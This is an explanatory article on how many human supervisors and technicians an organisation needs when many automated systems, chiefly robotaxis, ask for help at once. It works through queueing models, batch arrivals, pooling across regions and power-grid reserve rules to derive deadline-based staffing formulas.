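# Sizing staff reserves for human oversight when automated systems fail together

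## Supervisors, requests for help and reserve staff

A staff reserve is the spare human capacity that an organisation keeps for when many of its automated systems need a person at once. These systems, such as driverless taxis, warehouse robots or software agents that handle office tasks, work mostly unattended. Each needs help so rarely that one person can look after dozens of them, provided the requests arrive at different times. A power cut, a bad software update or a network fault can bring hundreds of requests in the same minute, far more than a team that was half idle an hour earlier can handle.

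The main example here is robotaxis, which carry passengers with no driver on board. Their fleets are growing quickly. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

Here, a supervisor is a person who answers requests from automated systems or intervenes in them. Robotaxi companies mostly use the title "remote assistant". Neither term implies constant monitoring. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle or group of vehicles, and they act only when a vehicle's software sends them a question.

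### From the request to the recovery

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how their remote staff work. The replies are guarded, but they outline how a request for help is handled. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that an Aurora driverless truck sends a request when a person's judgment would help, for instance at an unusual road closure. A specialist then gives information or advice, and the truck's software acts on it only if it finds a safe way to do so.

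Motional's reply to the senator gives an example of a request for help. A robotaxi encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. It stops, contacts the company's centre in Las Vegas, and sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked lane. The software checks the suggestion against current sensor data, and the car drives on if the way is clear.

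The wait between a request and the agent's first action is close to zero in a quiet hour. Handling time is the staff time a request takes after someone picks it up, so it excludes that wait. A shared emergency can make the wait much longer even if handling time stays the same. In its letter to Markey, Waymo puts the average time from request to advice, including the wait, at "a matter of seconds". It adds that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. This reduces the staff's work on an ordinary day, but it helps less when the cause of the question, such as a dead traffic signal, is still there five minutes later.

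When advice does not get the vehicle moving, or nobody is free to give it, the vehicle relies on a safe stop, a stable halted state that it can reach without human help. The standards body SAE International calls this the "minimal risk condition", and California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the state motor vehicle department's rules, contains nearly the same definition. Parr, Harvey and colleagues (2024) described eight scenarios in which a driverless car needs a remote operator, and in five of them the car makes such a stop before the operator does anything. As they point out, the stop gives a person time to work out what has happened.

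How much time a safe stop gives staff to respond is disputed. Aurora says an unanswered request should not affect the truck's safety, because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), objected that such arguments assume the vehicle can reach its safe stop unaided. The objection is fair, and it matters for staffing because a late answer can lead to a death, rather than just a delay, if some machines cannot stop safely by themselves. Even a stop that protects the passengers may inconvenience or endanger other people. California now requires companies to report each "vehicle immobilization", which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes as a stop in an active traffic lane after which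 somebody must retrieve the vehicle or drive it away.

### Advice, control, telephone lines and work on site

Remote advice takes the least staff time. California defines a remote assistant as someone who gives a vehicle information, advice or new goals but does not drive it. At Waymo, the exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a common pool to take the next request from any vehicle.

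Remote driving, also called remote control, occupies one person per vehicle for as long as it lasts, because that person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Tesla allows it as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less and can then drive at up to 10. Most of the other companies that Markey questioned rule remote driving out. Parr and colleagues suggest that driving may need a different workstation from advising, in which case a second operator would have to take over, and advisers could not be counted as spare drivers.

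People request help through emergency telephone lines, as when a police officer or firefighter finds a robotaxi in the way and calls the company. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, so a general call centre is not enough. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, one caller to Waymo was on hold for 53 minutes. After answering, staff still have to deal with the vehicle in the road.

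Some vehicles need a visit from a field technician. In *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (2022), Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues assume that a team must physically recover any vehicle that has stopped with a flat battery, with a damaged safety-critical system, or outside the conditions its makers designed it for. A California bill of 2026, SB 1246, calls these workers "local incident technicians", and the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill lists two tasks for them, dealing with the emergency services on the vehicle's behalf and moving it if necessary. Technicians usually spend much of their time travelling, and adding remote staff does not shorten their journeys.

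A supervisor who is free may not be qualified to take the next request. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request and leaves collisions, police contact and towing to a senior Event Response Team based in the United States. Parr and colleagues instead treat the roles as competencies that one operator can learn and switch between during a shift. Such cross-training makes a reserve more flexible, but each operator can still do only one job at a time. An operator who spends ten minutes on the phone with a fire captain can't answer requests for advice during that time.

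The terminology is also unsettled, which makes headcounts hard to compare between companies. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises a complaint that the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, "remote termination".

### Aircraft and software agents

Air traffic control has a similar structure. Parr and colleagues note that a 2020 United Nations working paper compared the remote management of vehicles to it. One controller is responsible for many aircraft in a block of airspace. The crews fly them and call when they need something, such as permission to change altitude around a storm. If the controller's radar display fails, every crew in that airspace needs the controller's attention within minutes. Unlike a vehicle, an aircraft cannot stop. The closest it can come to a safe stop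 is a holding pattern, which it can fly only as long as its fuel allows. Controllers also watch their traffic continuously, unlike Waymo's agents.

A company might run several hundred AI agents on its accounts, each free to read files but required to get an employee's approval before sending a payment. An agent pauses while its request waits in a queue. If a faulty update to the permission settings makes every routine step count as a payment, all the agents pause together, and the two or three employees who normally approve a handful of requests an hour face hundreds. The pause itself does almost no harm, since a paused agent doesn't block a road as a stopped vehicle can, but the work may have its own deadline, such as a payroll that has to go out by five o'clock.

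### Offered load and the worked example

The usual way to plan staff for ordinary requests is to calculate the offered load, which is the average number of supervisors that the requests keep busy:

offered load = request rate × handling time

If 1,000 machines each send 0.3 requests for help an hour, supervisors receive 300 requests an hour. At one minute of staff time per request, that is 5 hours of work per hour, or an offered load of 5. Ten supervisors would each be busy about half the time, so on these figures ten seems ample, perhaps even excessive.

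The request rate is an assumption because, according to Markey's office, all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles request help. The one-minute handling time is also an assumption, a round figure longer than Waymo's routine exchanges and much shorter than the aftermath of a collision.

If a single cause makes 600 of the 1,000 machines request help at once, ten supervisors need an hour to handle the requests, assuming each still takes one minute and no others come in. The last machines in the queue wait 59 minutes before a supervisor picks up their request. One of the five findings in Markey's report concerns signal delay. The companies' average one-way delays range from 0.1 to about 0.3 seconds, and those differences are negligible compared with a 59-minute wait.

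Such a failure barely changes the average offered load. If it happens once a year, its 600 minutes of work, spread over the year's 525,600 minutes, raise the offered load from 5 to about 5.001. A manager who plans from yearly averages will not notice the event, however carefully the figures were collected.

### What sets the size of the reserve

Reserve capacity is the supervisor and technician time left over from the ordinary load, and it counts only if staff can use it before the deadline. In the example, five of the ten supervisors are free on average. If every request needs an answer within two minutes, those five can handle about ten requests in time, and all ten supervisors can handle twenty if they let everything else wait, but the event produces 600. The size of the reserve needed depends on four quantities, which do not include the size of the fleet.

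A shared failure, also called a correlated or common-cause failure, occurs when one cause makes many systems fail or ask for help at about the same time. Planners first estimate the largest shared failure they judge credible, called the design event, and size the reserve to handle it. In the example, the design event is 600 simultaneous requests. How this number changes as the fleet grows depends on the cause. If Waymo adds 16,000 vehicles in new cities with separate power grids, the largest local blackout may involve no more vehicles than before, whereas a bad update sent to the whole fleet at once could involve five times as many.

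Response obligations specify which requests need an answer, from what kind of staff, and by when. The deadline may come from law, such as California's 30-second limit for answering the telephone, from a contract, or from physical danger, such as a vehicle stopped on a railway crossing. It also matters whether the deadline applies to the first answer or to the finished job, because a company could answer every emergency call within 30 seconds and still leave its vehicles in the road for hours.

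Backups are easy to overcount. Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, both run more than one remote centre. If a Waymo centre goes down, its work moves automatically to another. Zoox also says in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will cut the number of robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move sessions between centres. These measures help when a building is lost or a Saturday night is busy. A second centre adds little when 600 vehicles request help at once and the agents in both centres are already working on the same queue, and taking robotaxis out of service does nothing for those already stuck. Call-in staff, meaning trained people who are off duty or on other work and become available only after a delay, are also easy to overcount. Someone who needs 40 minutes to reach a desk cannot help meet a two-minute deadline, but may well arrive in time to help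 with the towing.

The remaining factor is the time needed to halt and recover the systems. If machines stop by themselves in a harmless place, a small team can recover them one by one over an afternoon. Machines that stop in traffic lanes create work for every other part of the operation, because each one leads to phone calls and perhaps a site visit until somebody moves it.

A staff-to-machine ratio contains none of the four. It is easy to compute from two headcounts. The example has one supervisor per 100 machines, and Waymo's figures of February 2026 came to roughly one agent on duty per 43 vehicles. An early version of SB 1246, as the California State Senate summarised it, would have fixed such a ratio for passenger services. But two fleets with the same ratio can take very different times to clear their design events. Suppose a fleet with 1,000 machines and ten supervisors has spread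 its machines over many cities and releases its software in small batches, so that its design event is 50 requests. Its supervisors clear them in five minutes, while the fleet in the worked example, with the same number of machines and supervisors, needs an hour. The ratio does not reflect the ordinary workload either. If every request took two minutes instead of one, the ratio would stay the same, but the ten supervisors would have no slack on a normal day.

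## Queueing models: independent requests and requests in batches

Planners who want more than a staffing ratio usually turn to queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Call centres have long used it to set staffing levels, and several published estimates of how many remote supervisors a vehicle fleet needs use the same formulas. The formulas work well on ordinary days, when machines request help independently of one another, but they produce large errors when a shared failure causes many machines to request help together.

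### The Erlang formulas

In the standard model, requests form a Poisson process: they arrive at a steady average rate, and a request is equally likely in any short interval, regardless of what happened just before. The worked example has 300 requests an hour, an average of 5 a minute, so some minutes have two requests and others have nine. A minute with 20 or more would occur about once in five and a half years, and a minute with 600 would practically never occur.

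Handling times also vary. The usual assumption is an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. In the formulas below, λ is the request rate, μ is the number of requests one supervisor can finish per minute, a = λ/μ is the offered load and N is the number of supervisors on duty.

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang published two formulas for this situation in 1917, for use in telephone exchanges. Erlang B applies when a request that finds everybody busy is lost. Suppose i supervisors are busy. A new request raises the number to i + 1 at rate λ, and a finished one brings it back down at rate (i + 1)μ. In the long run these moves must balance, so the probability of i + 1 busy supervisors is a/(i + 1) times the probability of i. Repeating the step from zero upwards makes the probability of i busy supervisors proportional to a^i/i!. The share of requests lost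 equals the share of time that all N are busy:

B = (a^N/N!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^N/N!)

With a = 5 and N = 10 this comes to 1.8%. Erlang C applies when requests wait for a free supervisor instead. The share that has to wait, C, and the mean wait are:

C = B / (1 − (a/N)(1 − B))

mean wait = C / (μ(N − a))

In the example, about 3.6% of requests wait for a supervisor. The mean wait is about 0.4 seconds across all requests and 12 seconds among those that wait, which is still short. The formula requires N to be larger than a, since otherwise the queue grows without limit.

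A shortcut called the square-root rule gives nearly the same staffing without the sums:

N = a + β√a

If supervisors were unlimited, the number busy at any moment would follow a Poisson distribution with mean a and standard deviation √a. The cushion above the average should therefore grow with √a, and the planner chooses β according to how rarely requests should have to wait. Ten supervisors for a load of 5 correspond to a β of about 2.24. With the same β, a fleet 100 times as large has a load of 500 and needs about 550 supervisors, which is only 55 times as many. Companies like large teams because of this saving, but the cushion has shrunk from 100% of the ordinary load to 10%, and the supervisors are now busy 91% of the time.

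### Models of vehicle fleets

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every road vehicle drove itself. In the model, 25.3 million vehicles are on the road in the busiest hour, and each requests help once per 397 hours of driving. The staffing target is for unanswered requests to be no more common than sudden medical emergencies in airline pilots. Meeting it would take 4,074 operators if each request lasted one minute and 37,538 if each lasted ten minutes. Both totals allow for 12-hour shifts and days off.

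For requests that take five minutes, tightening the target failure rate from 10^-2 to 10^-9 added only 6.3% to the staff. The increase is small because the load is in the thousands and, under the square-root rule, the reserve shrinks as a proportion of the load as the load grows. Smaller teams need a much larger proportional increase. In the worked example, keeping the share of requests that wait below one in a hundred takes 12 supervisors, and keeping it below one in a billion takes 24.

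Goodall also tested a severe event, modeled on the evacuation of lower Manhattan on September 11, 2001, by adding a million vehicles to the peak hour. On the night shift, 57% of requests had to wait, with a mean wait of 8 seconds. On the day shift, 16% had to wait, and the mean was under a second. The waits were short because the extra vehicles requested help at the usual rate, which raised the load by only 4 to 6%, and the scenario included no shared failure. Even so, most night-shift requests waited, although the team was large enough that fewer than one in 10,000 should have, because its spare capacity was a small percentage of its load. If the million vehicles had each requested help once at the same moment, the roughly 4,800 operators on an average shift would have needed more than 17 hours to answer them at five minutes each.

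Other researchers have modelled one dangerous manoeuvre instead of every possible request. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, studied self-driving cars that merge onto a highway. In their scheme a remote supervisor takes control whenever the merging car and a car already on the highway could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. Such a request cannot wait, so Erlang B is the right formula. Their theorem covers k supervisors who serve any number of on-ramps as one pool. If the cars arrive at each ramp as an independent Poisson process, the combined stream is also Poisson, and the fraction of dangerous merges that go unsupervised is simply B with k in place of N. The number of ramps matters only through the total arrival rate. (The theorem also requires that rate to be lower than a single supervisor's service rate. A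 system without a queue does not need this condition, and the numerical cases in the paper that call for dozens of supervisors don't meet it.)

The reliability figures depend heavily on whether the cars cooperate. When 30% of vehicles drive themselves, a team that can cover just over 90% of dangerous merges without cooperation can cover 99.9999% if the self-driving cars share their planned paths and make room for one another. Hickert and colleagues conclude that preventing requests is more powerful than adding supervisors. That seems right on ordinary days, but relying on cooperation also creates a new way for requests to arrive together. A network fault that stopped the cars from sharing their plans would reduce the same team's coverage towards 90% on every ramp at once. The calculation describes long-run averages in free-flowing traffic and does not include such a fault.

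Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, replaced the assumed traffic with a reconstruction of a real day. They used road-sensor counts from Wednesday, August 1, 2018 to simulate interstate traffic in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties second by second, and counted how many of the 1,097 merge points needed a supervisor at each moment. They varied the share of self-driving vehicles (25, 50 or 75%) and how well those vehicles cooperated. With cooperative vehicles, every scenario needed over 99% fewer supervisors than assigning one to each vehicle. In Los Angeles County at a 75% share, the busiest moment of the day needed 38 supervisors, compared with 15,329 at one per vehicle.

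Most of that reduction comes from the definition of the task. Supervising every merge in Los Angeles County, including merges onto an empty highway, would have taken 82 people at the peak, which is 99.5% below 15,329. Limiting supervision to dangerous merges and having the cars cooperate lowered the peak to 38. The study leaves out everything else that might make a car need help, such as a dead traffic signal or a closed road. The gap between peak and average is probably more useful for staffing. Los Angeles needed 12 supervisors on average and 38 at the peak, on a day that the researchers chose because it was ordinary.

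A dispatch centre has a wider mix of work. For *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, Cummings, Li and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff of the North Carolina Turnpike Authority and others about a regional road dispatcher's tasks, how often each comes up and how long it can wait. A message on an overhead sign can wait seven minutes at most, while paperwork can wait a whole shift. They then simulated an eight-hour shift 2,000 times using a discrete-event simulation, which generates tasks at random times and works through them in order of priority. Working dispatchers checked the model of current operations until they felt it matched their job.

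A single dispatcher was busy about 76% of the time on a normal day, above the 70% at which earlier research found people become overloaded. A few interactions a day with self-driving vehicles, plus brief checks on truck convoys three times an hour, raised the figure to about 82%. In an emergency such as a hurricane evacuation, it was about 84%. A brief of the study, the Collaborative Sciences Center for Road Safety's *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations*, adds that a second dispatcher would probably be necessary, and that two dispatchers who share all tasks cope better than two specialists.

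The difference between 82% and 84% looks too small to separate a normal day from a hurricane, partly because the measure is an average over a shift. If an otherwise idle dispatcher has ten urgent tasks at once for twenty minutes, the average rises by only four percentage points. The simulation could represent a sudden burst of requests, but the emergency runs instead use different task frequencies and durations for the whole shift.

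Queueing models also generally limit each supervisor to one request at a time. However, *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of ways to guide automated vehicles remotely through road works, found that one operator could manage several requests in parallel within limits, at least when alert and rested. This would shorten the effective handling time, perhaps considerably, but it would not make the requests independent.

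### Requests that arrive in batches

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020) analyses what happens when requests for remote vehicle support arrive in batches. In its model, when a car predicts trouble, software simulates many possible futures and sends them to different operators as a batch of small tasks. The same mathematics applies when 50 cars each send one request at the same moment. One stopped car can also generate more than one task. In many of the incidents that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews, police or firefighters had to contact remote assistance or disable the car's automation by hand.

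The effect of batches on staffing shows up most clearly with unlimited supervisors, because then nobody waits and the number of busy staff measures the demand directly. Let batches of n requests arrive as a Poisson process at rate λ, so that the offered load is a = nλ/μ. Consider a batch that arrived t minutes ago. Each of its requests is still in progress with probability p = e^(−μt). The number still in progress therefore has a mean of np and a mean square of np + n(n − 1)p². For Poisson arrivals, the variance of the total number in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the integral of this mean square over all values of t. The integral of p is 1/μ and the integral of p² is 1/(2μ), so:

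variance = λ × [n/μ + n(n − 1)/(2μ)] = a(n + 1)/2

This matches Daw and colleagues' formula. For single requests, n is 1 and the variance is a, as in the square-root rule. Batches of size n multiply the variance by (n + 1)/2. This factor assumes exponential handling times, under which the requests in a batch finish one by one. If every request took the same time, the whole batch would finish together and the factor would be n.

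Suppose the 300 requests an hour in the worked example come in batches of 50, so that a batch arrives every ten minutes on average. The mean number of busy supervisors is still 5, but the variance rises from 5 to 127.5 and the standard deviation from 2.2 to 11.3. If all requests took the same time to handle, the standard deviation would be 15.8. A planner who looks only at the hourly total would still schedule ten people. Daw and colleagues warn that treating batches as just a higher arrival rate always leads to too few staff.

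They also found that doubling the batch size doubles the staff required, while doubling the number of batches less than doubles it. In their peak-hour estimates for American cities, drivers in the Los Angeles area cover a little more than twice as many miles a year as those in the Minneapolis area, but the required ratio of operators to batch size rises only from 11.7 in Minneapolis to 21.5 in Los Angeles.

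The absolute numbers are less reliable. Both this study and Goodall's take the request rate from "disengagements" in California test reports, when a test car's automation gives up control or its driver takes over. GM's robotaxi company Cruise reported one every 5,205 miles in 2018. In their merge simulation paper, Hickert and colleagues cite a press report that Cruise's cars in San Francisco later triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, 1,000 to 2,000 times as often. The two figures measure different things in different years, but the second is much closer to what a remote team has to handle.

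### Idle staff and long waits

With the larger standard deviation and β still at 2.24, the square-root rule raises the staffing from ten to about 30. Daw and colleagues offer this kind of estimate only as a guide to intuition, because it assumes that many batches overlap, and in the example they rarely would. Thirty people can't start on all 50 requests in a batch at once, so some requests wait every time, but the team is over capacity for only about 40 seconds in every ten minutes.

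The paper uses two separate measures of failure: how often the number of requests in the system reaches the number of staff, and how often a new batch would push it above that number. The two are the same when requests arrive one at a time, but when requests arrive in batches, a centre can do very well on the first measure and still have too few free staff for every new batch.

The theory is simpler for large batches. Daw and colleagues let the batch size and the number of supervisors grow together in a fixed ratio. They proved that the number of requests in the system, divided by the batch size, comes to behave like a storage process, which is a model of the water level in a dam. The level jumps when a batch arrives and then drains along a fixed curve. Long and short handling times average out across a large batch, so only the timing and size of batches remain random. While requests outnumber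 supervisors, every supervisor is busy and the level falls in a straight line. Once there are fewer requests than supervisors, some supervisors are idle and the level falls exponentially towards zero.

In the worked example with batches of 50, ten supervisors clear ten requests a minute. If each request takes exactly a minute and all ten supervisors are free when the batch arrives, the first ten requests have no wait and the last ten wait four minutes. The mean wait is two minutes, nearly 300 times the 0.4 seconds for single requests. Another batch has a 39% chance of arriving within the five minutes it takes to clear the first, which would make the waits longer.

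Four out of five requests have to queue, even though the supervisors are busy only half the time over the day. Utilisation is averaged over all minutes, most of which are quiet, while the mean wait is averaged over requests, which all arrive in the few minutes when everybody is busy. A manager who sees staff idle for half their shift may therefore reasonably conclude that the team is too big.

Handling times may not average out in a shared failure. If 50 cars stop for the same reason, their requests will probably all be easy or all be hard. Daw and colleagues simulated batches in which some handling times copied others in the same batch, and found that the queue could behave quite differently than when handling times were independent. They left the general theory for later work. For example, if each request caused by a dead traffic signal takes three minutes to handle instead of one, the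 whole batch takes three times as long because there are no quick requests to offset the slow ones.

A more basic limit is that rare batches, even large ones, barely change the average load or the variance. If ordinary requests arrive singly and a batch of 600 comes once a year, the batch adds only 0.34 to the variance by the formula above, and the standard deviation rises from 2.24 to 2.31. The square-root rule would then add about a sixth of a supervisor. For such an event, the planner has to calculate how long the batch itself would take to clear instead of using long-run probabilities.

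### Pooling staff across regions

The usual advice from queueing theory is to merge small teams into a large one. Suppose three regions each have the worked example's load of 5 and a team of ten. By Erlang C, 3.6% of requests have to wait. If the regions merge, a joint team of 24 can handle the combined load of 15 with only 2.2% of requests waiting, using six fewer supervisors. Merging helps because the regions rarely peak together, so an idle supervisor in one can help another. In the three-county simulation, Hickert and colleagues also found that one joint team needed fewer people than three county teams, and that the saving grew with the required reliability.

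Tying staff to fixed places has the opposite effect. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) simulated delivery robots that need a person at one or both ends of a trip. In one set of runs, total staff hours stayed the same, but some workers moved from a roaming team to round-the-clock posts at the busiest points. Each post replaced three roaming workers. When the robots needed help at both ends, six posts could support only 16% of requests.

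Pooling loses much of its benefit when a failure hits every region at once. If 600 machines in one of the three regions request help at the same time, the joint team of 24 answers them in 25 minutes, while a separate team of ten would take an hour. If the same failure hits all three regions, there are 1,800 requests. Three separate teams of ten would clear them in an hour, but the joint team needs 75 minutes because pooling let the company employ six fewer people.

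Goodall suggests that a worldwide network of operators would perform better in a severe event. That is surely right for an earthquake or an attack on one city. But if a faulty update reaches every vehicle at once, there is no quiet region to borrow operators from.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If k regions each have a standard deviation of σ in the number of busy staff, and every pair of regions has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total is:

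σ × √(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

With independent regions this is σ√k, so 100 regions need a cushion only ten times that of a single region. With perfect correlation it is kσ, and pooling does not reduce the total cushion. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 regions need a cushion 33 times that of a single region, more than triple what the independent model allows for. As regions are added, the first term matters less and the cushion grows almost in proportion to their number. A company that uses the square-root rule to justify a small joint team is therefore assuming that ρ is very close to zero, and only data on past failures can support that assumption.

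## Calculating the reserve from the largest credible shared failure

Electricity grid operators face a problem similar to a supervision team's in a shared failure. A power station can fail without warning, and other sources then have to replace its output within seconds. Operators identify the largest single loss they consider credible and hold enough spare power to cover it, rather than sizing their reserve for the average fault. Planners can size a staff reserve in the same way, though the grid's history also shows how the method can fail.

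### The N-1 rule

Engineers call the rule N-1, because a system of N components has to keep working after it loses any one of them. Here N counts power stations and lines, not supervisors. According to the UK Energy Research Centre's explainer *What happened to our electricity system on Friday August 9th 2019?*, many operators carry enough fast reserve to cover the sudden loss of the largest generator or import cable. NERC's *BAL-002-3*, a North American reliability standard, requires reserve at least equal to the "most severe single contingency".

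The reserve therefore depends on the largest unit, not on total demand. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), NESO, the British system operator, prepares for a future largest loss of 1,800 megawatts (MW) because bigger plants such as the Hinkley Point C nuclear station will join the network. NESO will then need much more fast reserve even if electricity demand doesn't rise.

Britain's electricity grid normally runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and if it falls too far, generators disconnect and the whole system can collapse. Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved Britain's current reserve policy on May 28, 2026, in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026). NESO must keep the frequency between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after the loss of any single unit, such as a generator or a wind farm. It does not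 have to buy extra reserve to cover every case in which two units fail together, or in which a network fault also disconnects small generators nearby, but it will hold 200 MW more fast reserve than single losses require. NESO estimates that this will reduce drops below 49.2 Hz from once in about seven years to once in 23 years.

### The British power cut of August 2019

On August 9, 2019, the grid operator was holding reserve for a loss of 1,000 MW, slightly more than the largest single risk of 969 MW. At 16:52 lightning struck a transmission line. Such faults are routine, and protection equipment cleared this one in 80 milliseconds, but it led to further failures, which Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) describes. About 150 MW of small local generators disconnected, as their safety settings required. The Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm lost 737 MW through a control problem,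 and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station shut down, removing another 244 MW. The grid lost more than 1,130 MW within about a second.

The frequency now fell so fast that it tripped a further 350 to 430 MW of small generators with older, more sensitive settings. The reserve stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds, and the frequency began to recover. About a minute after the lightning, a gas turbine at Little Barford also shut down and more small generators dropped out. The total loss reached at least 1,990 MW, about twice what the operator had prepared for. The frequency fell below 48.8 Hz, and automatic equipment disconnected 892 MW of demand, cutting off 1.15 million customers. The local networks restored everyone's supply within 45 minutes.

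National Grid ESO, the system operator at the time, described the loss of both large generators as extremely rare and unexpected, and the rules did not require the operator to cover it. But Ofgem found that the reserve was too small even for a more ordinary event. A fault on both circuits of one line near Hull would have cut off the 969 MW group of generators and tripped small generators too, a total loss of at least 1,600 MW. The 969 MW figure was correct only if the first loss caused no others. A fleet planner can make the same mistake by counting only the cars that a blackout affects directly. Each stopped car may block others, which then request help too.

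### What "credible" leaves out

The main objection to planning for a credible event is that the planner rules out some events in advance, and one of those may happen next. In 2017 the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to study the risks of losses larger than the most severe single contingency.

Estimates of what is credible often assume that failures are independent. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, Bell (2026) points out that multiplying the probabilities of separate failures usually gives a very low probability of them happening together, but that a common cause can make this much more likely. Suppose two power stations each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both stations fail in one hour out of a million. A shared cause that disables both once in 100,000 hours makes the double failure about 11 times as likely.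 Bell adds that the British events that triggered automatic load shedding in the last 20 years involved correlated failures.

After reviewing near-simultaneous losses between 2019 and 2024, NESO changed its estimate of how often the larger ones occur from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. It attributes the change to newer data, not to a less secure grid. In June 2026, about three weeks after Ofgem's decision, NESO (2026) raised its fast-reserve requirement by another 200 to 400 MW because unexpected swings in power were becoming more common. It was still looking for the cause of these swings.

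The usual reply to the objection is that reserve is only the first tier of protection. Bell explains that grids also have automatic defences for events that are too unlikely to justify paying for reserve but too serious to ignore. These defences limit the damage whatever the cause. Britain's load-shedding scheme disconnects demand in eight stages, the first at 48.8 Hz. In 2019 the first stage cut off about 4% of national demand, which was enough to keep the grid as a whole running.

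The second tier, load shedding, can also provide less relief than expected. In 2019, disconnecting 892 MW of demand reduced the load on the transmission system by only 350 MW, apparently because about 550 MW of small generators stopped at the same time. Bell questions whether the scheme still suits a grid with so many small generators. Load shedding helps only when power is short. In April 2025 it operated in Spain and Portugal but could not stop a blackout that began with excessive voltage.

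For a supervised fleet, the equivalent of load shedding is a plan for which requests to leave unanswered. In the worked example, ten supervisors can finish only about 80 of the 600 requests in ten minutes. Those 80 answers may prevent most of the harm if supervisors start with machines stopped on railway crossings or in front of fire stations, but many will go to machines that could have waited if supervisors take requests in order of arrival. The company has to choose the order beforehand, and choose it carefully. On the grid in 2019, the first stage of load shedding disconnected two hospitals and Newcastle airport.

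### How many supervisors a deadline requires

Let M be the number of requests that arrive at once, w the staff time each one needs in minutes, and D the number of minutes within which staff must finish them all. Let b be the average number of supervisors whom ordinary requests keep busy during the event. A team of N supervisors has ND minutes of working time before the deadline. Ordinary requests use bD of those minutes, and the event needs Mw, so:

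(N − b)D ≥ Mw

Dividing by D and adding b to both sides gives the smallest team that can meet the deadline:

N ≥ b + Mw/D

In the worked example, M is 600 and w is 1. The ordinary load of 5 falls to 2 during the event, because only the 400 unaffected machines still send ordinary requests. Eight of ten supervisors are therefore free to handle the failure, which takes them 600/8 = 75 minutes. The ten could finish in an hour only if the other 400 machines sent no requests. A 30-minute deadline requires 2 + 20 = 22 supervisors, and a 10-minute deadline requires 62.

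A deadline for starting work can be much harder to meet than one for finishing it. If a supervisor must pick up every request within 30 seconds, nobody can finish one request in time to start another. The company would need 602 supervisors, 600 for the event and two for the ordinary load, compared with ten on a normal day. It cannot solve this by hiring, so it has to reduce the number of simultaneous requests or accept missing the deadline. California's 30-second rule is easier to meet because it covers only calls from the emergency services.

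The formula gives a minimum. It assumes that staff can divide the work perfectly, which they can't do when handling time is long compared with the deadline. If each request takes four minutes and the deadline is ten, a supervisor finishes two and has two minutes left over. The 600 requests then need 300 free supervisors, although the formula gives 240. Uneven handling times also raise the number needed. If requests average one minute and follow the exponential distribution common in queueing models, 60 free supervisors would leave about 22 requests unfinished after ten minutes and would finish the last in nearly 14 minutes on average. Reducing that average to ten minutes would take about 104 free supervisors. A target such as 95% of requests within ten minutes needs far fewer supervisors and is often more sensible.

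Errors in M and w can matter even more. If each of the 600 requests takes two minutes, meeting the 10-minute deadline requires 122 supervisors instead of 62. Records of past shared failures are the best guide to M, and experiments with supervisors give some idea of how w changes under pressure.

Some machines can wait longer than others. Suppose 60 of the 600 have stopped in dangerous places and need an answer within five minutes, while the rest can wait an hour. The urgent requests need 60/5 = 12 free supervisors. Answering all 600 within the hour needs only 600/60 = 10, so the 12 can handle everything, and a team of 14 is enough once the ordinary load is included. Answering all 600 within five minutes would take a team of 122. The saving depends on sorting the requests correctly, so the software must distinguish dangerous places from harmless ones during the failure.

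### Backups that arrive late or not at all

Call-in staff who arrive after A minutes can work only for the remaining D − A. If C of them come, the condition becomes:

(N − b)D + C(D − A) ≥ Mw

With ten supervisors on duty and a 30-minute deadline, the eight who are free supply 240 of the 600 minutes of work. Twelve more people on duty would supply the other 360. If the extra staff arrive after 20 minutes, each has only ten minutes to work, so 36 are needed instead of 12. If they arrive after 25 minutes, 72 are needed. With a 60-minute deadline and a 20-minute delay, three are enough.

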